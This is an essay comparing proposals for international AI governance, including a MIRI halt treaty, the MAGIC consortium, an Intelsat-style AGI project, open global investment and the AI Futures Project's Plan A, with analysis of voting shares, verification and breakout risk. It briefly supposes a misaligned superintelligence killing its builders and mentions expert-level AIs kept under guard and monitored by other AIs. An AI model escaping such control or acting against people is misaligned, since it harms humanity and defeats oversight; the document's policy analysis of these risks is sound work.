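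An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids this weakness. Published with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), it has the same compute limits but sets up an International Superintelligence Agency. The agency's council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. A simple majority can order an inspection, so no country can block one alone. The agency would also keep the details of lawful training runs to itself, while the later draft sends them to the US and Chinese governments. The later draft is somewhat less fair and less protected against a veto, but the two governments that matter most are more likely to sign it.

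A state that wants to leave the agreement must give a year's notice, and during that year it must hand over or disable all its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even then, the other parties may act against it under Article XII. These terms were written with North Korea in mind, which withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

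### How states might get there

Scher and colleagues describe a possible sequence of steps, since they don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. It starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The two countries would next set up secure channels between officials, report their most consequential AI systems to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement is the fourth of six stages, and the last two are solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it.

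MIRI's *AI governance to avoid extinction* had earlier proposed a similar sequence. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI development. They would then coordinate a halt. The early steps would be useful even to governments that never agreed to a halt, since any other limit on AI would also require them to know where the chips are.

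Delay makes the later steps harder. Chips spread, and a government that expects inspectors in a year has time to build a secret data centre first. More seriously, once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must control what people do with it as well as stop the training of new ones.

### Why not a joint project or a shorter pause?

The authors' main argument against a joint project is that nobody, including a regulator or an international body, knows how to align an AI much more capable than people. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument and compares such a project to a team of alchemists, who can't turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can.

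This is an argument against building superintelligence now, whoever owns the project. It doesn't apply to a joint project that stays well below superintelligence or waits until the science is better. Scher and colleagues include a cautious, monitored project among their conditions for ending the halt. The disagreement is about whether researchers could learn to align superintelligence by working carefully with steadily stronger models. People who think this could work will see much less reason to wait.

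*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on LessWrong, objects to a joint project on more practical grounds. Many proposals for such a project borrow the name of CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics. The post prefers an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, arguing that political agreement should come first because it makes room for technical work. Its author would still support a joint project that came together with a credible pause, so the dispute is about which to negotiate first.

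A milder treaty would regulate large training runs without banning them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of recent proposals, recommends a compute threshold above which developers would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. The MIRI authors again answer that an auditor can't certify a model as safe when nobody knows how to make it safe.

The authors accept that a halt of about five years might also reduce the risk substantially. They still want an agreement that can last for decades, because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is and governments can end a halt early more easily than extend one about to expire. They add that mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power would take years to address even if alignment turned out to be easy.

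Some people hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough, while ones that are may already be too dangerous to trust with it. The plan could therefore fail, which is a good reason not to depend on it. But AI could still help safety researchers in the meantime, and a long halt would keep them from working with better models.

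### Four objections

**The world would forgo great benefits.** The authors admit this and also expect losses for industry and financial markets. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier draft, compared AI with the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments banned under the Montreal Protocol. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while the chip designer Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion on the stock market. The two figures measure different things, but they show how much weaker the commercial resistance to the Montreal Protocol was.

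The authors reply that people would keep the AI they already have, and that specialised systems could go on improving. That would preserve a great deal, but not the general models that might have sped up science and medicine. They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies that loss. A government that put the chance much lower, or doubted that a halt would reduce it, could reasonably decide otherwise.

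**The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead and reach superintelligence first.** The paper lists losing the lead as a cost, but a halt would freeze the lead more than erase it. American companies would keep their existing models, and Chinese companies could not lawfully train new ones above the limit to catch up. The restrictions on chip research would also slow China's efforts to make better chips of its own.

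Scher argues that this chance is worth nothing, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill the people who built it and everyone else. That is a good reply to someone who expects the winner to lose control, but it won't persuade an official who thinks American companies would probably keep control and Chinese ones might not.

**A research ban would be hard to police.** Scher himself called verifying such a ban one of the plan's weak points. Large training runs need buildings and electricity, but a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI. It is also unclear whether American courts would accept the ban. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled whether that violates the right to free speech.

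In reply, Scher and colleagues point out that few people would need watching. They estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work, and protect those who report violations. Most researchers also prefer to obey the law, and it's hard to build a career on work that nobody is allowed to fund or publish. This answer is fairly good for large, organised projects but poor for small groups, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

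The reply also assumes that people do the research. In August 2025, the authors thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so their proposal let people keep running them. Amodei has since said that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors. An agreement signed now would therefore have to control what the strongest existing models work on, or withdraw them from use. Controlling their work would need much more intrusive monitoring, and withdrawing them would remove some of the benefits the agreement is meant to preserve.

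**It is unclear how the halt would end.** The paper suggests that governments might lift it once alignment researchers have solved problems reliably for years, experts agree on which methods work, strong controls limit misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and a monitored project is in place to build the technology. None of the treaty's fifteen articles contains these conditions. The agreement has no end date, though the parties must hold a review conference every three years. Miotti's treaty is a little more specific: an international agency would study powerful AI and could lift the ban when it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

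Supporters of Plan A, a rival proposal for slow and supervised development, think that a halt without a plan for ending it wastes the time it gains. They argue that safety researchers learn more from capable models, which the halt would deny them, and that the longer an agreement has to last, the more likely it is to collapse. One can answer that nobody today could write a sensible test for safety methods that don't exist yet, and that the council could approve larger runs whenever researchers made a good case for them. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations and other work that the technical body considers safe, but progress on alignment would depend on how generously officials granted them.

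The voting rule makes an exit even harder. The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the halt, and whichever expected to lose the resulting race would have a reason to judge the evidence of safety insufficient. If one government was convinced the problem had been solved but couldn't convince the other, it could not lawfully leave with its chips. It would have to wait, hand them over, or break the agreement.

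## One project shared by several states

A halt leaves open who would eventually build AGI and who would control it. Proposals for a shared project follow three models: a scientific laboratory like CERN, a closed consortium with a monopoly, and a commercial body like Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites.

### A laboratory or a closed consortium

A "CERN for AGI" would be a public laboratory that its member governments paid for and ran jointly. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that the members could be a group of Western allies or most of the world. The great powers might accept this more readily than an American project. But the laboratory would need huge public funding, take years to set up and perhaps work more slowly than a company. It would also be hard to keep secure. CERN's physicists have little reason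 to hide their results, but an AGI laboratory would have to stop spies from copying its models while employing staff from many countries, some of them perhaps under diplomatic protection.

CERN also does not need a ban on rivals, because few others could afford its equipment. Nor does ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, because no single country could replicate it. In AI, however, several companies already pay for their own frontier training. Bostrom doubts that any joint laboratory feasible today would be large enough to gain a commanding lead over them.

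Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, centre their plan on a worldwide ban on training models above a set amount of compute at any institution other than MAGIC. They suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same as in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Member governments would order cloud providers to refuse larger runs, and would later track AI chips and restrict their export. The plan calls for a monopoly rather than inspections of finished models because a system might become dangerous during training, so somebody has to watch the run and be able to abort it.

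MAGIC would first try to build models that are about as capable as the best existing ones and that it could prove safe. It would build stronger models only after that succeeded, and if the proof failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet that safer designs can work. MAGIC might therefore spend years on this first step, and everyone outside it would face something much like a halt during that time.

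The consortium would work in one isolated facility in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Its scientists would undergo strict background checks and could go to prison for leaking secrets. *Taking control* (2023) adopts the same plan and argues that it would bring the most dangerous AI research under democratic oversight. Hausenloy and colleagues admit, however, that many separate research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one isolated facility, and they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They would also let every state join the ban and share the benefits, such as new medicines, while admitting far fewer people to the most sensitive research.

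The proposal deliberately does not address whether governments would agree to it. That is a large omission, since the United States and China would both have to stop their own companies' frontier AI work and rely on a facility that neither controlled.

### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat is a more promising precedent for a shared project that the United States would join. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, presents it as a complement to the CERN model, on the grounds that AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks.

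In the early 1960s, the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also impress developing countries. In 1962, Congress created the company Comsat to set up a global satellite system with other nations. The likely alternative was a private monopoly under AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve developing countries. The US government negotiated with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it feared Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. The partners formed Intelsat under an interim agreement in August 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, and its network covered every continent by 1969.

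Members paid for the system and voted in proportion to their expected use of it. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61 votes out of 100. (Forethought puts the figure at 60.1, but the listed shares add up to 100 only with 61.) Countries that joined later could take no more than 17 per cent between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below about 50.6 per cent (0.83 × 61), still enough to win an ordinary vote.

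Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after sixty days over certain urgent matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5. Britain's 8.4 votes were just short of that number, but Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly enough, so the Europeans on their own could delay such a decision but not stop it.

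The European governments accepted these terms partly because the agreement required a later renegotiation, when everyone expected a smaller American lead in technology to give Europe a stronger position. The permanent agreement, reproduced in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in February 1973 and capped any member's voting share at 40 per cent. Important decisions now needed the support of either at least four board members who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three board members, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States could still deny the others a two-thirds majority, but a nearly unanimous board could overrule it. Comsat, which had managed the system from the start, handed over that role by 1979.

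By the 1980s, private companies could afford satellites. Hecker (2005) describes what followed in *Telecommunications*, testimony to Congress for its audit office. President Reagan decided in 1984 that competition with Intelsat was in the national interest. New competitors complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax, while some of its own members thought governments took too long to agree on decisions in a changing market. Intelsat became a private company in July 2001. The Luxembourg satellite operator SES completed its purchase of Intelsat in July 2025 (SES, 2025).

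Forethought draws several lessons from Intelsat's early years. Governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance, and the leading country may gain more from doing so than from acting alone. Weighted votes can keep that country in charge while giving its allies a say over the most important decisions. A small group can agree quickly if it postpones the hardest questions. The founders can also steer the technology itself. Intelsat chose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which suited poorer countries better than AT&T's design because they needed cheaper ground stations. But Intelsat is a single success, studied mainly through its first decade, so it shows that such a project is possible but provides little evidence of how often one would work.

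### Why AGI is harder to share

Each new member made Intelsat more useful to the others. The 19 countries on the founding list could be linked in 171 pairs, and the 85 members about ten years later could be linked in 3,570. The United States also needed other countries' consent to reserve radio frequencies and build ground stations. AGI would work well for a single owner, so the strongest commercial reason for bringing more countries into Intelsat doesn't apply to it. Sharing AGI would also reduce any military advantage it gave.

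Forethought recognises that AGI would matter much more to armed forces than satellites did, which would make governments less willing to share it. But it also sees two differences that favour a joint project. The United States relies on Dutch and Taiwanese companies to make its chips, whereas it could have built the satellites without its allies. AGI might also create so much wealth that even a small share would be worth having. That could persuade a government concerned mainly with prosperity, but a share of the profits wouldn't compensate one that expected to lose its military security.

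Rivals did Intelsat little harm at first. The Soviet Union's competing system, Intersputnik, stayed small, and later competitors took some of Intelsat's business without endangering anyone. A rival AGI project could force the shared project to hurry, or could build a dangerous system first, so the shared project needs a much stricter monopoly than Intelsat had.

Renegotiation might favour the United States this time. It gave up some future influence over Intelsat because it expected its lead to shrink. MacAskill's draft treaty for AGI postpones the permanent terms until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the American lead might have grown, and the United States might have all the chips it needed. Its allies would do better to settle the most important terms before AGI, while they can still withhold something the United States needs.

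### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's proposal, written for Forethought and published in January 2026, is for a project with nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their role in the chip supply chain.

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. He leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later. The history of Intelsat gives this some support, since China joined eight months after Taiwan's government withdrew in December 1976. But the project would then depend on a country with no founder's rights for its most advanced chips. MacAskill suggests Taiwan could invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps on better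 terms in return for providing chip factories.

Members would ban unapproved frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models. Governments could help make the training runs larger by ordering chips years ahead, building power stations and relaxing planning rules. MacAskill wants the project to start fairly soon because, on current trends, the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and politicians might then be unwilling to pay for one ten times larger. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Kill switches and divided model weights would be meant to discourage the United States from seizing the project.

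A country outside the project could also be "in good standing" if it did not attack members or train above the limit without permission. It would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and the right to trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. However, the draft treaty lists the right to buy frontier chips as a benefit of membership, so a country in good standing might be unable to build much computing power of its own.

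MacAskill calls his support for the plan tentative and has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own improvement only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment. Both would weaken the case for such an unusual organisation.

### Who could pass or block a decision

Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent, an average of less than 2 per cent each. The plan sets aside 10 per cent for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23 per cent to new members, including companies. Forethought describes the main idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

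With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could by itself pass ordinary decisions and block major ones. A major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need about another 14.7 per cent of the votes and the agreement of five other founders to pass one. Any four of the other founders could also block a major decision, however little equity they held.

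The United States and the eight other founders would together have 67 votes, just above the 66.7 they needed. If every outside shareholder opposed a decision, almost any one founder could block it by voting no. In practice, the United States would usually seek some outside votes as well. It would need about 31 per cent of the votes it didn't hold, close to the 32 per cent it needed for an important decision under Intelsat's interim rules.

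The major decisions on Forethought's list include which company to hire, what limits to place on the AI's values, when to deploy a model, and how to enforce or amend the treaty. American officials could therefore veto enforcement against their own country. The list doesn't mention decisions to start or pause a training run. A safety policy, which members would have to adopt by a two-thirds vote, might restrict those decisions, but otherwise the United States could apparently make them alone.

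The figures change if some of the equity has no votes. Companies can buy shares but can't vote. Only governments with more than 1 per cent of the investment sit on the board, so the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing may not carry votes either. If the project sells its remaining shares in stages, many won't have an owner at first. The table shows the figures when only voting equity is counted.

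| Equity that carries votes | Total votes | American share | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10 set aside for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| The founders' equity and the 10 set aside, before any sales | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| The founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States alone would have two thirds of the votes once 22 per cent of the equity carried none. If the 10 per cent set aside had no votes, this would happen when 12 of the 23 per cent for sale was either unsold or held by companies. The United States would already have more than two thirds on the day the project opened, before any of the 23 per cent was sold.

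The founders would then be the only check on American power, but the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out the rule that two thirds of the founders must agree. Under that text, the United States might be able to amend the treaty alone. MacAskill clearly doesn't intend this, since he wants real limits on American power over the most important decisions. The drafters could fix the gap by adding the founders' rule to the treaty or by limiting the United States to 52 per cent of the votes in use.

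### Why governments might join

The project would secure the United States a dominant position in AI while other countries shared the cost. It would have first claim on the best chips, which the supplying countries could agree to withhold from rivals. Foreign researchers might be more willing to work on a project their own governments had joined. Forethought also expects some of the best American researchers to prefer a project with international checks to a purely national one.

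Sharing the costs would help less than it seems to. If countries in good standing get their 10 per cent free, the holders of the other 90 per cent have to pay the whole bill. The United States, with its 52 per cent stake, would pay 52/90 of it, or about 58 per cent. For a trillion-dollar training run, that is roughly $580 billion. This is cheaper than a national project of the same size, but private investors now pay for most frontier training, so the government doesn't have to.

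The allies could also put pressure on Washington. They might threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, or start a joint programme of their own, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill admits that such threats are far from what governments would consider today. He thinks the threats would become more plausible if leaders expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly, because a country left out might then lose all its power. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as another invention like electricity, which would give them less reason to accept a joint project.

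The partners would join because, if the United States is going to build AGI anyway, joining gives them a small say in it instead of none. In return, they would give up the right to develop frontier models independently, which is the smallest sacrifice for countries that have no frontier company.

### The risk of a project without China

A project shared by the United States and its allies would remove some competition, mostly among American companies, since the other founding states have produced no frontier models in recent years. China would face a single, better-funded opponent that planned much larger training runs and threatened to cut off China's AI trade. Forethought lists racing or conflict as a possible result of leaving China out. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the added hostility could outweigh the benefit of having fewer teams.

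MacAskill answers that a large lead would let the project slow down when AI became dangerous, and that China would gain something by staying out of the race. That gain looks small, because China has a little under a fifth of the people outside the founding countries and so would receive only about 1 per cent of the equity as a non-member. As a member, it could buy at most 23 per cent, too little to block a major decision alone. China would also have to trust a group led by its main rival to keep its promises after building AGI.

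Some of this danger would exist without the project, because American companies would still be racing China. But if China responded to the project by spending more or stealing the models, the project could lose much of the time its lead was meant to provide.

### Investors instead of governments

Bostrom proposes to spread ownership without creating an international organisation. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies would build AGI, regulated by a host government, probably the American one, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares. The host would promise not to seize the companies or force foreign investors to sell. Each country's holding might be limited to, for example, 20 per cent, and some shares could carry many more votes than others.

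Bostrom argues that open investment would be quicker to set up because it relies on ordinary company law and property rights. It would also give rich and powerful people in many countries a personal reason to oppose a seizure. He compares it with American nationalisation using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If all Americans owned an AGI project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For the world's existing shareholdings, it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Open investment would therefore be a little less unequal, but most people would still own almost nothing.

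*Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a page on the forum LessWrong, rates the models based partly on Bostrom's remarks and partly on its authors' judgment.

| | National project | CERN model | Intelsat model | Open investment, one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs massive government funding? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time to set up | Years | Years | Years | Months |
| Would existing AI companies accept it? | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
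| Difficulty of protecting its technology | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Concentration of power | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Prevents rival projects by itself? | No | No | No | No |

The "low" rating for concentration of power is doubtful. One of Bostrom's illustrative share classes has a thousand votes per share, which could leave a few founders in control of a company that millions of people partly owned. Critics also question whether any government would keep its promise not to seize a company that had become vital to national security. Bostrom replies that investors still buy American government bonds, which suggests they trust the country's financial commitments. But a government could be far more tempted to take control of AGI than to default on a debt.

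Bostrom accepts that an intergovernmental project might be better in some respects. Other countries might see it as more legitimate, and the United States would be less likely to tax away part of their profits. China might also be more willing to close its own AGI projects in favour of a joint body than of an American company, even one in which it could invest equally. He considers both outcomes very unlikely at present. His model could include a ban on rivals, but its ordinary version leaves several companies competing. He says a pause in AI development would fit better in a different proposal.

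## Arrangements that combine the two

Some plans would let several frontier developers continue under common rules, and others would use a halt and a joint organisation in sequence. The most detailed is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China slow AI development together. *Plan A* recommends this course but doesn't predict it. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

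### How Plan A would work

In the scenario, the US government concludes in the late 2020s that it can't control AI while the race continues, and that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage. The president proposes joint regulation, and China accepts. Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who contributed some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the authors find this believable because China has similar fears about AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side can audit. The authors think the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

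| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Around 2030 | The United States and China make the deal, register their chips and stop development for a time |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at AI as able as the best human experts, and vast numbers of these systems work on alignment |
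| Around 2040 | Governments give aligned AI the final say over powers such as nuclear launches, and superintelligence follows |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, set out the plan's principles in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The parties would ban the use of AI to rapidly speed up AI research. Developers would publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations would stay private. Companies and countries that are behind would get time to catch up. Progress should be reversible, so each side could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed.

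This slowdown would give up much less than a halt would. In the scenario, economic output grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and governments later have to limit growth to one doubling a year. Only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and a payment to every citizen replaces wages.

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it did, Kokotajlo would expect a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, which he likens to Russian roulette. He still prefers Plan A to every alternative he knows.

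Plan A lets several companies in several countries train frontier models in monitored data centres, rather than halting training or merging it into a single project. The companies may not exceed the current ceiling or let AI rapidly improve itself. They own their models but can't keep their methods secret. Each government regulates its own companies, and the US and Chinese governments negotiate any rule on which their regulators disagree. Other countries join as observers with little say in decisions, in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

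### What national developers add

Because the companies stay under national control, nobody has to set up a global regulator or divide the equity in a joint project. Governments can read each other's rules and negotiate until they match. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026) argues that open research would also prevent a monopoly, because a newcomer with enough money could buy chips and build a frontier model. The industry might come to resemble car manufacturing, with many makers in many countries.

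Open research would help outsiders judge whether a model is safe, but it would also help anyone trying to cheat. The co-author compares full openness with a system in which auditors live in long-term isolation and can send out almost no information.

| | Full openness | Isolated auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world | 90% | 0% |
| Progress that a secret project could copy | 38% | 7% |

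These are one person's estimates, but they show what a closed consortium such as MAGIC would gain in security and lose in outside scrutiny.

Openness also weakens the commercial reason to do research, since competitors can copy the results. The authors welcome this for research that makes AI more capable, but it applies equally to safety research, which governments would have to subsidise. Openness may also not slow capability research enough. Romeo Dean, another co-author, has accepted that regulators must do most of the slowing, according to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement.

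Another commenter there doubts that regulators could. He imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a method for making its model smoother to use. Academics suspect that the method also made the model smarter. By the time American officials raise the matter with their Indian counterparts, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. He thinks such rules would slow progress by a factor of two at most, and that the companies and countries most willing to bend them would come out ahead. A single joint project would avoid this problem because it would have no competitors to copy it.

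In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards models that keep learning after release. American regulators want a ban, because such a model could acquire abilities that nobody has tested, but Chinese regulators see no problem. The US president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that this is only half an agreement, because two governments that could each cripple the other's economy would want to know in advance how to settle their disagreements. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that visible research followed by hard bargaining would still be better than the present situation. That is probably true, but delay favours the developer, because a new method seems to stay legal under Plan A until enough powerful governments agree to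 ban it. The MIRI draft instead prohibits a large training run until both governments approve it.

The critique also warns of surveillance, because governments would have physical access to nearly all AI use when most business and politics depended on AI. The plan would allow at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide for AI use with a promise not to store users' data, and up to 100 billion for use without one. Kokotajlo answers that the plan would still work with much more private use. He also thinks the other likely futures are worse in this respect, because fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI and the public would see less of what they did.

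### A managed slowdown or a full halt?

The scenario calls a full halt Plan S and includes it as a serious alternative. One co-author wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The team prefers the managed slowdown mainly because they expect any agreement to decay.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives an international slowdown about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6.7 per cent annually, and an agreement would have a 25 per cent chance of surviving intact for 20 years and a 12.5 per cent chance for 30. Alexander notes that the START and New START nuclear treaties lasted for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The sooner an agreement is likely to fail, the stronger the paper's case for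 using capable AI in alignment research while the agreement lasts.

The co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent after ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50 per cent after ten years of crude limits on computing power, and 20 per cent without a slowdown. The 50 per cent figure is for a halt-like policy with no exceptions for safety research, but the MIRI draft allows some. Comparing a well-run slowdown with a well-run halt would be fairer and would presumably show a smaller gap.

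Supporters of a halt can also make its collapse less dangerous. One commenter proposes that the parties destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make advanced ones. He estimates that if the race resumed, it would take 10 to 20 years to get back to training frontier models, which would leave time to revive the agreement. One Plan A author called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little under Plan A, might get ahead of a world that had stopped. The commenter replied that chips seem to wear out after about five years, and that governments willing to destroy their own factories would probably also bomb a secret project they discovered.

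Plan A explains more fully than the MIRI draft how the pause would end. Expert-level systems first work under guard, monitored by AIs from other companies and countries. Researchers use the expert-level systems to build systems they can trust more and eventually, if possible, systems whose alignment they can prove. If that fails, the pause continues. Someone still has to decide when the evidence is good enough, and the US and Chinese governments still have to agree. Plan A divides one very large decision into many smaller ones and provides better evidence for each, but one of the early decisions could be wrong. People who think expert-level AI is already too dangerous to control will not consider this an improvement.

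Rules that permit progress also might not hold as the stakes grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan restrains software while computing power rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more computing power makes a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times faster. At that rate, an acceleration that would have taken a year before the deal would take about 15 days in 2033 (365/5² days) and 14 hours in 2040 (365/5⁴ days). Anyone who broke the deal could also start using all the methods that had been published and then banned.

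In the earlier condition for compliance, growth raises R, the value of keeping the agreement, because the parties are getting rich. It also raises B, the value of a successful breakout, and lowers d, the chance of catching a cheat in time, because it leaves so little time to do so. Plan A relies on the threat to destroy data centres to keep the balance in favour of compliance, but Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat, since doing so might also destroy most of the economy.

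How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If a runaway acceleration was coming anyway and would almost certainly have been fatal, making it faster adds little danger. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented the acceleration, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments freeze the construction of chips and factories and let software improve slowly. A commenter on Plan A thinks a similar policy might by itself gain 15 to 30 years. The main drawbacks of this approach are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that the most efficient designs may reason in ways people can't read. Forethought's best argument is that governments could switch later by building more chips if software turned out to be the more dangerous route, whereas a government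 that had already built the chips would be very reluctant to destroy them.

### Pooling the computing power

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* (2026) proposes to put most frontier computing power in one international organisation while states keep the means to stop that organisation. It would develop AI in a few remote, monitored sites and could use its most advanced systems only for limited purposes, such as safety research and defence. It would have a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work about two years after France proposed it in 1950. As conditions became more stable, states would regain control of some of the computing power to run approved models.

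MAGIC's founders would also have concentrated development in one place, but this plan gives individual states more power over the organisation. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off the organisation's chips remotely, and as a last resort a state could attack its sites. The low threshold makes it hard for a few large states to protect a dangerous project, but it also makes it easier to shut the organisation down for political reasons. If every state had one vote, the 27 members of the European Union could alone shut down an organisation of 90 countries.

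The plan would start with a coalition of willing European states, possibly just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Such a coalition would have far less than half of the world's computing power. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. The paper argues that middle-sized powers could still build frontier models together, but that would add a competitor, and without the United States the organisation could pool at most a quarter of the total. To bring in the great powers, the plan would have France and Britain warn that they might act against unsupervised AI projects, with missile strikes as the last step. The plan's author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

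### Who could defect at each stage?

Other plans put the halt first. The MIRI draft allows for a monitored joint project once the halt ends. A Narrow Path, as summarised in the multi-sovereign proposal, would ban superintelligence for about 20 years while governments built the institutions to supervise it, and only then allow safe advanced AI. The table shows where each sequence is most vulnerable.

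| Order of steps | While the parties set it up | While it runs | When the limits loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed slowdown, then superintelligence | A government that hides chips before inspectors arrive | Companies with lenient regulators | Any country with many chips and a store of banned methods |
| Halt, then a joint project | A government that hides chips before inspectors arrive | A small secret group using ever cheaper methods | The project's host, or a government that restarts alone |
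| Pooled computing power, then a gradual return to states | The United States, by keeping its chips | The host states, or the organisation's own executive | Every state that gets chips back |

Hidden chips threaten all three arrangements in different ways. Under a halt, lawful developers stop making progress, so even a small secret project gains on them every year. They continue under Plan A, and Alexander reports an estimate that a project with the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than ten years to become decisive. The greater danger under Plan A is that a government later openly takes control of the data centres it already has.

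A joint project after a halt has the opposite pattern. During the halt, nobody has a frontier project worth seizing. Once the joint project starts, its host has the only frontier project, and everyone else has been idle for years. Before lifting the halt, the members would need to agree on who hosts the project and how they could disable it.

Pooling computing power first is the hardest way to start, because the United States would have to hand over most of the world's frontier supply before anyone else had shown that they would keep their promises. Starting with a halt or a managed slowdown would let each government keep its chips while the parties tested the inspections.

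Kokotajlo now favours an even earlier step: the United States would regulate its own companies, then invite China to match the rules. Until China agreed, it would have no commitment to break. He expects American restraint to slow China as well, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. If he is wrong, the United States could lose its lead within months, so it would need to be able to reverse the first rules quickly.

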